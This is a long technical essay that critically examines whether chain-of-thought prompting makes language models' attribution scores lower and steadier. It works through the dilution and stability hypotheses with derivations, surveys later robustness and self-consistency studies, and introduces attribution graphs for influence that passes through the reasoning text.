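In GPT-J, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of the relevant tokens on all four datasets and with all four methods. Wu and colleagues had expected the scores to rise. They describe the results for the two smaller models as fairly consistent with those for GPT-J.

Scores also fell on the film reviews, where accuracy rose. So a model can answer more questions correctly while the relevant words of the question have less measured influence on the answer token. This is evidence against the simplest attribution-based explanation of the improvement, that written reasoning makes the answer more sensitive to the relevant words.

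Under standard prompting, Wu and colleagues found larger scores on tokens in general, whether or not they were relevant, and the distribution had a longer tail of very large values. The lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting therefore do not show that the model gives less weight to the relevant words in particular. The published plots do not show the relevant tokens' share of the total, so that share could have risen or fallen.

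One example hints that their share may have risen. Wu and colleagues coloured each token in a film review example by its score relative to the average. Under standard prompting, the tokens just before the answer scored highest. Under chain-of-thought prompting, all the scores were smaller, but earlier tokens mattered more by comparison. With the gradient norm, the word "positively" also stood out. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was using more relevant parts of the text. However, this is a single example, and "positively" comes from the reasoning, not the review.

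### The dilution hypothesis

Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores fall because of "dilution". Chain-of-thought prompting puts more text before the answer, so the model spreads its attention over more tokens and each one has less influence.

Part of the effect on attention weights comes from the number of tokens. The weights in a head sum to 1, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token a weight of 0.005 if there were 200 tokens and 0.002 if there were 500.

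Gradient scores don't have a fixed total, but they can shrink for the same reason. In the simplified attention head described earlier, the output at position $t$ is $o_t = \sum_j A_{t,j} V h_j$. The head computes its weights by applying the formula that turns logits into probabilities to a set of matching scores $s_j = u \cdot h_j$, where the vector $u$ depends on position $t$. For an earlier position $j$, the derivative of the output is

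$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial h_j} = A_{t,j}\left[V + (V h_j - o_t)\,u^{\top}\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing what the head copies from position $j$, and the second is the effect of changing how much weight that position gets. Both are multiplied by $A_{t,j}$, so if extra text cuts that weight to a third and the bracket stays about the same, the gradient through this head also falls to about a third.

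However, extra text does not necessarily reduce a token's weight by much. Suppose one token has a matching score of 10 and all the others have 0. Among 200 other tokens, its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + 200)$, or about 0.991. Among 500 others, it is still about 0.978. A head that singles out an important word can still do so in a much longer text, so the claim that dilution occurs in these particular models needs evidence.

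The first coin-flip example has 23 words in the standard prompt and 62 in the chain-of-thought prompt, while the first film-review example grows only from 25 to 34. If the added length lowers the scores, they should fall more on coin flips than on film reviews. Wu and colleagues use coin flips to illustrate the datasets with the largest falls, which is consistent with this explanation. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a rough check.

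The word counts also show that much of the extra text is already in the prompt before the model writes anything, so some of the fall could come from the longer worked examples rather than the model's own reasoning. A researcher could test this by padding the standard prompt with irrelevant text to the length of the chain-of-thought prompt, or by keeping the chain-of-thought examples and making the model answer immediately. Wu and colleagues report neither test.

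*Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026) separates the effect of distance from the effect of text length. It measured the matching scores before the step that makes the weights sum to 1, because that step lowers the weights whenever the text gets longer. The scores between the answer token and an important reasoning step still fell as the step moved further back, by 19.2% in the final layer of Qwen3-8B but only 3.3% in the last suitable layer of Gemma-4-31B. Reasoning text also puts the question's words further from the answer, so distance may have lowered the scores in GPT-J as well. The difference between the two newer models makes it hard to guess by how much.

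Dilution does not usually improve accuracy. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on prompts that contained several problems. The models performed worse, and 10% to 16.5% of their attention still went to earlier problems that no longer mattered. If chain-of-thought prompting dilutes the question's influence but still raises accuracy, some other benefit must outweigh the dilution. Perhaps the reasoning text already contains the information from the question needed for the answer, in which case a score taken at the answer token captures only part of the question's influence.

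### Steadier scores when the question is reworded

To test score stability, Wu and colleagues rewrote the coin-flip and maths questions by hand, changing the sentence structure while trying to keep the vocabulary and meaning. In one maths problem, the model has to work out how many cookies Amir and Cody eat in total. The original first gives Cody's number as three times Amir's and then gives Amir's as 5, and the reworded version reverses the order. They chose the relevant tokens before running any model, and each token had to appear in both versions.

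In GPT-J, the average scores of the relevant tokens differed less between the original and reworded sets under chain-of-thought prompting than under standard prompting. The same was true for both datasets in GPT-2 XL and for maths in GPT-Neo. But for GPT-Neo on coin flips, Wu and colleagues say that the trend "does not seem to quite hold".

Smaller scores naturally produce smaller differences. Suppose that rewording raises the average score from 10 to 14 under standard prompting and from 2 to 2.8 under chain-of-thought prompting. The difference shrinks from 4 to 0.8, but both scores rise by 40%. Dividing the change by the average would remove this effect of scale, but Wu and colleagues publish plots instead of values, with the two prompting styles on different axes. For maths in GPT-J, they describe the scores under chain-of-thought prompting as relatively constant even on a much finer axis,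 so the proportional change was probably smaller there too. For the other cases, they tell readers to allow for the difference in axes, which establishes that the absolute change was smaller but leaves the proportional change unclear.

The rewording also changed a smaller share of the chain-of-thought prompt than of the other prompt. Wu and colleagues reworded the questions in the worked examples as well as the test questions, but the reasoning that follows a question can stay the same, as it does in the coin-flip example about Jamey and Teressa. This alone could make the chain-of-thought scores steadier. Rewording only the test question would have avoided the problem.

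The comparison is also limited by averaging scores over a whole dataset, where a sharp rise in a word's score in one question can cancel out a sharp fall in another. A better measure would match each relevant token with the same token in the reworded question.

### Tighter clusters over repeated runs

Wu and colleagues also ran five questions from each dataset 20 times, sampling the output so that it varied. They chose relatively simple questions to suit the small models. If a relevant word appeared more than once in a question, they kept its largest score. They report that the scores clustered more tightly under chain-of-thought prompting.

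The maths problems give the clearest evidence. In GPT-J, the clusters were much tighter under chain-of-thought prompting with all four methods. In GPT-2 XL they were noticeably tighter, apart from a few outliers, and in GPT-Neo the difference was less distinct. On the other three datasets, Wu and colleagues describe the clusters as tight but concede that standard prompting may produce less spread because it allows so few answers.

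Under standard prompting, the text before the answer is the same in every run, as long as the model starts with "The answer is". The gradient depends only on that text and on which answer token the researcher is explaining, so runs that end in the same answer must have identical scores. All the variation comes from runs with different answers. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the reasoning text also varies, so the scores can differ even when the answers agree. If a researcher compared only runs with the same answer, standard prompting would appear to produce no variation in scores.

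On coin flips, one of the four methods cannot show any spread at all under standard prompting. The contrastive gradient norm compares "yes" with "no", and reversing the comparison does not change its size:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i}(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}) \rVert_1 = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}(z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}) \rVert_1$$

The score is thus the same whichever answer the model gives, and chain-of-thought prompting cannot improve on a spread of zero.

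On maths questions, GPT-J gave between 9 and 16 different answers in 20 runs of each question under standard prompting. Under chain-of-thought prompting, Wu and colleagues counted between 9 and 18 distinct outputs, and they point out that the scores clustered tightly despite this variety. But for this count they treated two outputs as distinct if either the reasoning or the answer differed, so 17 distinct outputs could include only a handful of different answers. The scores would then explain fewer different tokens, which could make them less spread out even if the model used the question in the same way. Counts of the final answers alone would show whether they varied less than under standard prompting.

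### What the authors concluded and left open

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting measurably changes the scores, even in models too small for the prompting to generally improve accuracy. They suggest that the prompting leads models to consider the words of a question "in a more stable manner", which "may induce" more consistently accurate answers. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* repeats this suggestion, also using "may". None of the three comparisons tests whether stable scores explain consistent answers.

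Wu and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They call for tests on larger models, where chain-of-thought prompting helps more, and on more questions and datasets. They chose the relevant tokens by their own judgement and would prefer a more systematic method, such as using language-processing software or paid annotators. They note that different gradient methods gave significantly different values, and recommend checking the findings with other tools.

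No one appears to have published a study that repeats the 2023 comparison on larger or newer models, using the same gradient scores and both prompting styles. The closest newer studies compare attention weights, which are related to gradient scores but not the same.

### Attention to the input in newer models

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, studied instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They used GPT-4o to pick out the words that state each requirement, then measured how much attention a model gave those words while writing its answer, with and without reasoning beforehand. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, which resembles the fall in gradient scores on relevant tokens.

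Here, however, reasoning mostly made the results worse. On one set of instructions, 13 of 14 models followed fewer of the requirements when they reasoned first. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in the main plots, attention to the requirements dropped more in cases where reasoning hurt the result than in cases where it helped. Some of the overall drop in attention must come from the longer text, because Li and colleagues used ordinary attention weights. Length is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups of cases, since they found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well the models followed instructions.

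The evidence on tables is more favourable to chain-of-thought prompting. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, tested models on 2,000 questions and statements about tables. With the tables in a simple text format, chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.2% to 67.2% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.0% to 62.4%. The paper's attention measurements therefore come from models whose answers improved, unlike most of the 2023 results.

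Their main measure is the table's share of the attention that goes to the input. The input consists of the system prompt (general instructions to the model), the table and the question. In symbols, for one generated token,

$$\text{table share} = \frac{\text{attention to the table}}{\text{attention to the system prompt, table and question}}$$

The denominator excludes the reasoning text. If that text takes half of all attention and every part of the input loses half of its attention, the table's share stays the same. Simple dilution therefore does not change this measure, though it can change the scores in the other two comparisons.

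The table's share, averaged over everything the model wrote, was higher under chain-of-thought prompting than under direct answering, especially in the middle and late layers. Because this average includes the reasoning text, where the model keeps referring to the table, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for the tokens of the final answer alone. The share was still higher in the earliest layers, by 1.85% in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and by between 1.52% and 13.56% in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but it was slightly lower in the middle-to-late layers. They conclude in their summary that the increase persists at the final answer, but their figures support this only for early layers.

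Wang and colleagues explain the later fall by saying that the reasoning text has already collected the relevant information, so the later layers can attend to that text instead of the table. This is plausible but incomplete, because the table's share is calculated without counting attention to the reasoning text. The share falls only if the table loses proportionally more attention than the rest of the input, which could happen if attention to the system prompt does not fall. Wang and colleagues did find that the system prompt attracts a lot of attention while contributing little to the output.

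A slight fall in late-layer attention could lower performance in some models but not others. Wang and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. In TAMA, a Llama-based model trained further on tables, blocking the first quarter lowered performance by 58.8 points, while blocking the last quarter lowered it by only 6.5. In Qwen models, performance fell sharply whichever quarter they blocked.

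Wu and colleagues measured all their scores at the answer token, so they would have missed any rise in the question's influence during the reasoning, like the rise in attention to the table.

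## Whether steady scores explain consistent answers

The suggestion by Wu and colleagues that steadier scores may lead to more consistently accurate answers rests on four premises:

1. Attribution scores on the relevant tokens are steadier under chain-of-thought prompting than under standard prompting.
2. Steadier scores mean that the model uses the question more steadily.
3. Steadier use of the question makes answers more consistent.
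4. More consistent answers are more often correct.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. Wu and colleagues tested only the first.

### How much steadier the scores are

Some of the steadiness may come simply from the scores being smaller. Suppose a relevant token scores 6, 10 and 14 in three wordings of a question under standard prompting, and 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 under chain-of-thought prompting. The standard deviations are 4 and 0.4, so the second set looks ten times steadier. Dividing each by its mean gives the relative spread, which is the same for both:

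$$\frac{4}{10} = \frac{0.4}{1.0} = 0.4$$

Relative spread is not always the better measure, though. Contrastive gradient times input estimates how much a word adds to the lead of one answer's logit over another's. A drop in that contribution reverses the answer if it is larger than the lead. If "no" leads "yes" by 2, a drop of 4 reverses the answer but a drop of 0.4 does not. A defender of the stability account can therefore reasonably prefer absolute spread, but would have to show that the leads stayed about the same. If the lead also shrank tenfold, to 0.2, a drop of 0.4 would reverse the answer. This defence does not apply to the gradient norm, which measures sensitivity rather than a contribution to any answer's lead.

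Repeated runs of the same question raise a different problem. Under standard prompting, the scores can spread only because the answers differ. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the share of runs that end in "yes", and let $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$ be a token's scores for the two answers. The variance of its scores is then

$$p(1-p)\,(s_{\text{yes}} - s_{\text{no}})^2$$

If one answer scores 3 and the other scores 5, an even split between them gives a variance of 1, and a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.19. The model computes exactly the same probabilities each time it answers, and only the random draw of the answer differs. The spread in scores therefore results from the inconsistent answers, so using it to explain them would be circular.

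Under chain-of-thought prompting, scores can also differ between runs that agree on the answer. With $S$ for a token's score and $a$ for the answer, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid a)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid a]\big)$$

The first part is the spread among runs that give the same answer, and the second is the spread between answers. Under standard prompting the first part is always 0, so chain-of-thought prompting cannot reduce it. The tighter clusters that Wu and colleagues saw must come from the second part. Comparing original and reworded questions avoids this circularity because the text before the answer changes. That comparison is better evidence for steadier scores, although the problem of scale remains.

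### Steady scores and steady reading

A model that answered "yes" to every coin-flip question, regardless of what was asked, would have very steady scores, all close to zero. A model can therefore have steady scores while ignoring the question. This possibility matters here because the scores under chain-of-thought prompting were also low.

Scores can also be unsteady because a model understands both wordings of a question, as one of Wu and colleagues' worked examples illustrates. In the original wording, a coin is heads up, "Inga does not flip the coin" and "Elanor does not flip the coin". Deleting one "not" produces one flip, which changes the correct answer from yes to no. The reworded version has "Inga and Elanor both do not flip the coin". Deleting its only "not" produces two flips, which leave the coin heads up, so the correct answer stays the same. Measured by leave-one-out removal,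 "not" would therefore have a decisive influence on a perfect reader's answer in the first wording and none in the second.

Gradient scores may not behave this way, because they measure the effect of tiny changes rather than deletions. But the example shows that steady scores and steady use do not always go together. Rewording a question changes each word's role, even when the question's meaning stays the same. The scores also capture only direct influence, so a change in how the model reads the question could alter the reasoning text without changing the scores.

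### From steady use to consistent answers

A model that takes the same information from two wordings of a question will plausibly tend to give the same answer to both. But it could pick out the right numbers every time and still subtract correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. When tokens are sampled, chain-of-thought prompting also adds dozens of randomly chosen tokens before the answer, any of which could change the reasoning.

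The 2023 study offers little direct evidence about answer consistency, because for chain-of-thought prompting it counted distinct combinations of reasoning and answer, not distinct answers. These counts still give an upper limit, since a model cannot produce more different answers than different combinations. On one maths question, GPT-2 XL gave 16 different answers in 20 runs under standard prompting and at most 8 under chain-of-thought prompting. Across the 15 pairings of a model with a maths question, the number of different answers must have fallen in three, cannot have risen in two, and could have risen or fallen in the other ten.

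The coin-flip results give another rough check, because the models answered both the original and the reworded questions. GPT-2 XL fits the stability account because its scores became steadier and its totals for the two wordings moved closer together, from 18 and 26 correct under standard prompting to 25 and 25 under chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-Neo also fits, since neither its scores nor its totals became clearly steadier. GPT-J does not fit, because its scores became steadier but its totals did not. These totals are a poor substitute for answer consistency, because the 25 correct answers in each version could be to different questions, and guessing would also give 25.

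On maths, GPT-J's scores became steadier while its accuracy barely changed. This is compatible with the premise about consistency, because a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### Whether reasoning protects answers from rewording

Researchers don't need attribution scores to test how written reasoning affects the consistency of answers. They can reword or otherwise alter a question and compare how often the answer changes with and without reasoning.

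Rewording a question can change the answers of models that reason. In *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo used chain-of-thought prompting to answer GSM8K problems and their paraphrases 40 times each. The share of correct answers rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that across several models and benchmarks, 15–30% of questions received at least two different answers when reworded.

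Average accuracy can hide answers that change with the wording. A model that scores 50% on two questions might always answer one correctly and always miss the other, or it might answer each correctly in half of the wordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by splitting the variance in correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to its wording. All the variance comes from the questions in the first case and from the wording in the second. For some models, changes that preserved the meaning accounted for up to half of the total variance. Paraphrasing lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points in Claude Opus 4.5 and by at most 1.2 points in the open models, while typos and spacing errors lowered it by 6.5 to 9.4 points. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues report that sensitivity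 to the prompt persists across reasoning settings.

Experiments that compare reasoning with direct answers give mixed results. *CodeCrash* (2025) measured how much accuracy models lost in predicting the output of programs when misleading text was added to the programs. GPT-4o lost 12.5 points when answering directly and 3.9 with chain-of-thought prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting also reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 15.6 points to 7.8, but it increased Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 9.3 to 15.3. Misleading text also differs from a neutral rewording, because working through a program step by step can reveal that the text is false.

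*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) altered the instructions given to code-writing models and found no consistent advantage to prompting with or without chain-of-thought reasoning. Replacing words with synonyms did the most damage without reasoning, while changing word forms was among the most damaging changes with it. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) measured how often answers flipped as questions were altered more strongly, and found broadly similar trends under direct and chain-of-thought prompting.

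Current models may already judge simple rewordings so consistently that there is little left to improve. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models judged ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with or without thinking mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each matched on ten pairs without thinking and nine with it, but a difference of one pair is too small to mean anything. When the scenarios varied the demographic group of the people involved, DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent in three of ten cases without thinking and in one with it.

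*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which concerns questions about what other people believe, offers the most favourable interpretation. It argues that earlier models largely had the necessary skills but that unusual prompts could easily disturb them, and that reasoning has made models harder to disturb. Part of its evidence is that reasoning models score higher than models that do not reason, but the two groups also differ in their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

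### The bound on robustness

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, represent the question as a vector $x$. Each reasoning step computes a new state from the previous state and the question, so the model's state after $k$ steps is $h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x)$. Rewording the question changes $x$ by $\delta$, which changes the state after $K$ steps by $\varepsilon_K$.

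The analysis assumes that $f$ cannot amplify changes without limit. Changing the previous state alters the next one by at most $\gamma$ times as much, and changing the question alters it by at most $C$ times as much. If $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the change after one step to the change in the question, then

$$\lVert \varepsilon_K \rVert \le \left( A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^K) \right) \lVert \delta \rVert$$

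When $\gamma$ is below 1, $\gamma^K$ shrinks towards 0 as the number of steps grows, which leaves

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a change in the input, but that even unlimited reasoning cannot eliminate it. Some effect remains because the model processes the altered question again at every step.

The formula gives an upper limit on the change. If that limit is above zero, the theorem cannot guarantee perfect robustness, but the actual change may still be zero. For example, a model could turn "Ana and Ben both flip the coin" and "Ana flips the coin. Ben flips the coin." into the same internal state and give the same answer to both, and the inequality would still hold.

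The limit rises towards its final value as steps are added, because the first step starts from the same blank state in both versions. Only the change in the question can affect that step, so $A$ cannot be larger than $C$. With $A = C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is 1.5 times $\lVert \delta \rVert$ for one step and 1.75 times for two, and it approaches 2 times $\lVert \delta \rVert$ as more are added. The claim that longer reasoning helps therefore has to rest on experiments.

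Those experiments used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the same questions under many different prompts, and the researchers measured how varied the answers were on a scale where 0 means every prompt produced the same answer. Variation generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, then levelled off within the 16 steps tested. Accuracy did not necessarily rise with the number of steps, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute to harder questions needing more steps. The experiments compared longer with shorter reasoning and did not include standard prompting.

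One of the models is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on reasoning, so it can be compared with the ordinary version. On MATH, its variation score was 0.158 against 0.366 for the ordinary version, and its accuracy was 64.8% against 45.8%. On GPQA, its variation score was also lower, at 0.371 against 0.467, but its accuracy was only 28.5% against 26.6%. The GPQA results show that answers can evidently become a good deal more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

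### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

A model that answers 12 to every maths problem is perfectly consistent and almost always wrong. More generally, let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer to some question, and let $c$ be the probability that two wrong answers to it are the same. The probability that two independent samples agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 c$$

If $p$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.1, the samples agree about 20% of the time. Raising $c$ to 0.8 increases agreement to about 45% without producing more correct answers. If $p$ then falls to 0.1, agreement rises to about 66%.

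Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured $c$ in two Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched on and off. The weights stayed the same, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Each model answered every problem eight times. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model were:

| Benchmark | $c$ without reasoning | $c$ with reasoning | Distinct answers without reasoning | Distinct answers with reasoning |
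|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 | 542 | 334 |
| AIME (contest maths) | 0.096 | 0.193 | 324 | 152 |
| AMC (contest maths) | 0.163 | 0.594 | 122 | 52 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.609 | 0.744 | 4 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.590 | 0.771 | 10 | 10 |

The effect had the same direction in the 8-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks. A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the averages for the two conditions cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each condition, and $c$ was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Written reasoning thus makes answers more consistent, as the stability account predicts, but part of the extra consistency comes from repeating the same mistake.

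Agreement is still some evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the majority answer in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark it tested, though no correlation exceeded 0.6. In one of the worst cases, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

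Accuracy can also improve while answers become less dependable, as happened with Gemini Pro 1.5 in the tests by Meincke and colleagues.

### What voting adds

Self-consistency voting uses the link between agreement and correctness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 reasoning texts per question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% with a single greedy answer to 74.4%. The share of samples that gave the most common answer also correlated strongly with accuracy.

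Voting works when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. On a question with two possible answers and a 60% chance of being right each time, the majority of three samples is right with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

If the chance is 40% each time, the same calculation gives 0.352, so voting makes the result worse. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the mistakes are scattered. For example, if 40% of samples are correct and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers, a large enough vote almost always picks the correct answer, but it almost always fails if the 60% all agree on one wrong answer.

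Consistency and accuracy rise together, but this doesn't clearly support the stability account, because voting does not steady the model's use of the question in any single run. Voting helps only when the runs differ. Greedy decoding is perfectly consistent, since it gives the same answer every time, but it was less accurate than the vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, on a set of algebra questions. A single sampled answer was right 19.7% of the time and the greedy answer 23.6%, while a vote among ten samples reached 25.3%. When they replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps only high-probability continuations and so produces less varied text, the vote of ten reached only 21.2%.

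Voting can also reverse a loss in accuracy from chain-of-thought prompting. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's accuracy fell from 84.8% with standard prompting to 79.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, and voting raised it to 86.3%. Some of the loss therefore came from variation that chain-of-thought prompting introduced, with individual reasoning texts going wrong in different ways.

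*Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) takes the vote across different phrasings of a maths problem, different orders of the worked examples and different languages. Each kind of variation improved accuracy. If phrasing had no effect on the model's answers, combining phrasings would have added nothing beyond ordinary resampling.

### The best case for stability

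The stability account is stronger than the 2023 results suggest. GPT-J could hardly solve any of the maths problems, so processing them more steadily could not have helped much. The account should be tested on questions that a model can solve in some wordings but not others. *Paraphrase and Solve* shows that such questions exist, including one that GPT-3.5-turbo solved in every sample after it was paraphrased. Steadier processing might also explain only part of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which would still be useful to know.

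Even there, steadiness alone does not explain higher accuracy. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time in one wording and 30% in another. If it came to treat the two wordings alike and solved both 60% of the time, its average accuracy would not change. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, rewording produced large improvements about as often as large losses, so the account is incomplete without a reason why a steadier model would settle at the better rate.

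There is one way in which steadiness could raise accuracy by itself. Let $g(s)$ be the probability of a correct answer when the relevant words have influence $s$. If $s$ varies between runs with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then for small variations the average accuracy is approximately

$$g(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g''(\mu)\, \sigma^2$$

The second derivative $g''$ describes how the curve bends. If accuracy peaks at a moderate influence, $g''$ is negative near the peak, and any spread in influence lowers average accuracy. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at its usual level of influence, but 60% of the time at half or one and a half times that level. Alternating between those two extremes gives 60% accuracy, even though the average influence is unchanged. If accuracy instead rises in a straight line from 60% at the low extreme to 80% at the high one, alternating gives 70%, the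 same as staying in the middle, so steadiness makes no difference.

The account is therefore a claim about the shape of this curve, which the attribution scores do not show. The average score also fell along with the spread, and that drop could have moved the model to a better or worse part of the curve.

### A test of the stability account

A proper test would begin with a model and a task where chain-of-thought prompting clearly improves accuracy. The researchers would write perhaps ten versions of each question and match every relevant token across them, choosing only words that do the same job in each version. For question $i$ with a set $T_i$ of relevant tokens, an average relative spread would be

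$$R_i = \frac{1}{|T_i|} \sum_{t \in T_i} \frac{\operatorname{sd}_j(S_{t,j})}{\operatorname{mean}_j |S_{t,j}|}$$

where $S_{t,j}$ is the score of token $t$ in version $j$. The scores should always explain the same contrast, such as the correct answer against the model's most common wrong one. Otherwise a change of answer would automatically change the scores.

If the stability account is right, accuracy should rise most on the questions whose spread falls most under chain-of-thought prompting. Researchers should measure the spread on half of the versions and accuracy on the other half, and control for each question's difficulty and the length of the reasoning text. They could measure consistency separately with a statistic from *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), the proportion of the variance in correctness that comes from paraphrasing.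 If that proportion fell but accuracy did not rise, the result would support the link to consistency but not the link to correctness.

A correlation would not show that steadiness causes the improvement, because easier questions might produce both steady scores and correct answers. To test for causation, the researchers could next hold the reasoning text fixed, strengthen or weaken the model's attention to the relevant words as it answers, and record accuracy at each strength. This would measure the curve $g$ directly. They should do the same to irrelevant words, to check that any loss of accuracy does not simply come from disturbing the model.

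If accuracy barely changes across the range of direct influence seen under standard prompting, steadier influence cannot explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. If accuracy has a clear peak, the researchers could restore the spread of influence found under standard prompting while keeping the average the same. Dividing the resulting fall in accuracy by the whole gain would give the share of the gain that depends on steadiness.

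## Influence that passes through the reasoning text

Wu and colleagues' scores measure only direct influence, the effect of a question word on the answer when the reasoning text stays the same. But the question also affects the reasoning text itself, so a question word can have a low score even when the answer depends heavily on it.

### What a fixed reasoning text leaves out

Under chain-of-thought prompting, the probability of an answer $a$ is a sum over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might write. A slight change to the question $q$ affects this sum in two ways:

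$$\nabla_q\, p(a \mid q) = \underbrace{\sum_r p(r \mid q)\, \nabla_q\, p(a \mid q, r)}_{\text{reasoning text fixed}} + \underbrace{\sum_r p(a \mid q, r)\, \nabla_q\, p(r \mid q)}_{\text{reasoning text changes}}$$

An ordinary gradient score starts from one reasoning text the model has already written, so it omits the sum on the right.

The gradient does not capture influence that passes through the reasoning text because the model chooses discrete tokens. When it picks a token, such as "tails", that token's embedding becomes part of the input. A tiny change in the question's embeddings slightly changes the probability of "tails", but the model almost always picks the same token and so gets the same embedding, which makes the gradient through this step zero almost everywhere.

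Even when the reasoning text is held fixed, the gradient captures some of the question's influence through that text. The model's internal vectors at the position of "tails" still depend on the question, because attention brings in information from earlier words, and the gradient passes through those vectors. It leaves out only the question's effect on which words the model wrote.

That effect can be most of the influence. In the coin-flip question, suppose the model writes that the coin shows tails with probability 0.9 if Ana flips it and 0.1 if she leaves it alone, and that its answer always agrees with what it wrote. Suppose also that the model is close to guessing under standard prompting. The probability of answering "no" could then be:

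| | Ana flips the coin | Ana leaves it alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, reasoning text fixed at "tails" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, new reasoning text for each question | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

When the reasoning text is held fixed, the word "flips" has less influence than it does under standard prompting. Its total influence, which includes its effect on the reasoning text, is eight times as large.

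The low scores Wu and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a rise in total influence, but they don't show that one occurred. GPT-J's answers often did not follow from its reasoning, so influence through the reasoning text was probably weaker in that model than in this example.

### Two question tokens and one reasoning token

Suppose that a question contains the tokens A and B, and that the model writes a single reasoning token before its answer. An attribution method gives each written token's sources as shares:

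| | Share from A | Share from B | Share from the reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Directly, B outweighs A by three to one. But the answer draws mostly on the reasoning token, which in turn draws mostly on A. Adding the two routes gives the total influence of each:

$$\text{A: } 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.77 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.23$$

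In total, A outweighs B by more than three to one, so the direct scores put the two tokens in the wrong order.

Direct scores can also stay the same while the model's use of the question changes. Suppose that after a rewording, the reasoning token draws equally on A and B, and the answer's own shares don't change. The direct scores are still 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, but A's total falls from 0.77 to 0.45 and B's rises from 0.23 to 0.55.

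### Attribution graphs

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) extends this calculation to texts of any length. Its framework, CAGE, applies an existing attribution method to everything the model writes, not just the answer. For each token the model writes, the method scores all the tokens before it. These scores become the edge weights of a graph whose nodes are the tokens.

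Edges in the graph run only from earlier tokens to later tokens that the model wrote, a rule Walker and Ewetz call causality. The weights on the edges into each written token must be non-negative and sum to 1, so CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and divides the remaining scores by their sum.

Let $\mathbf{A}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share that token $i$ draws directly from token $j$. (The matrix has nothing to do with token A.) Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the influence over routes with two edges, multiplying again gives routes with three, and so on. Total influence is the sum over routes of every length:

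$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1}$$

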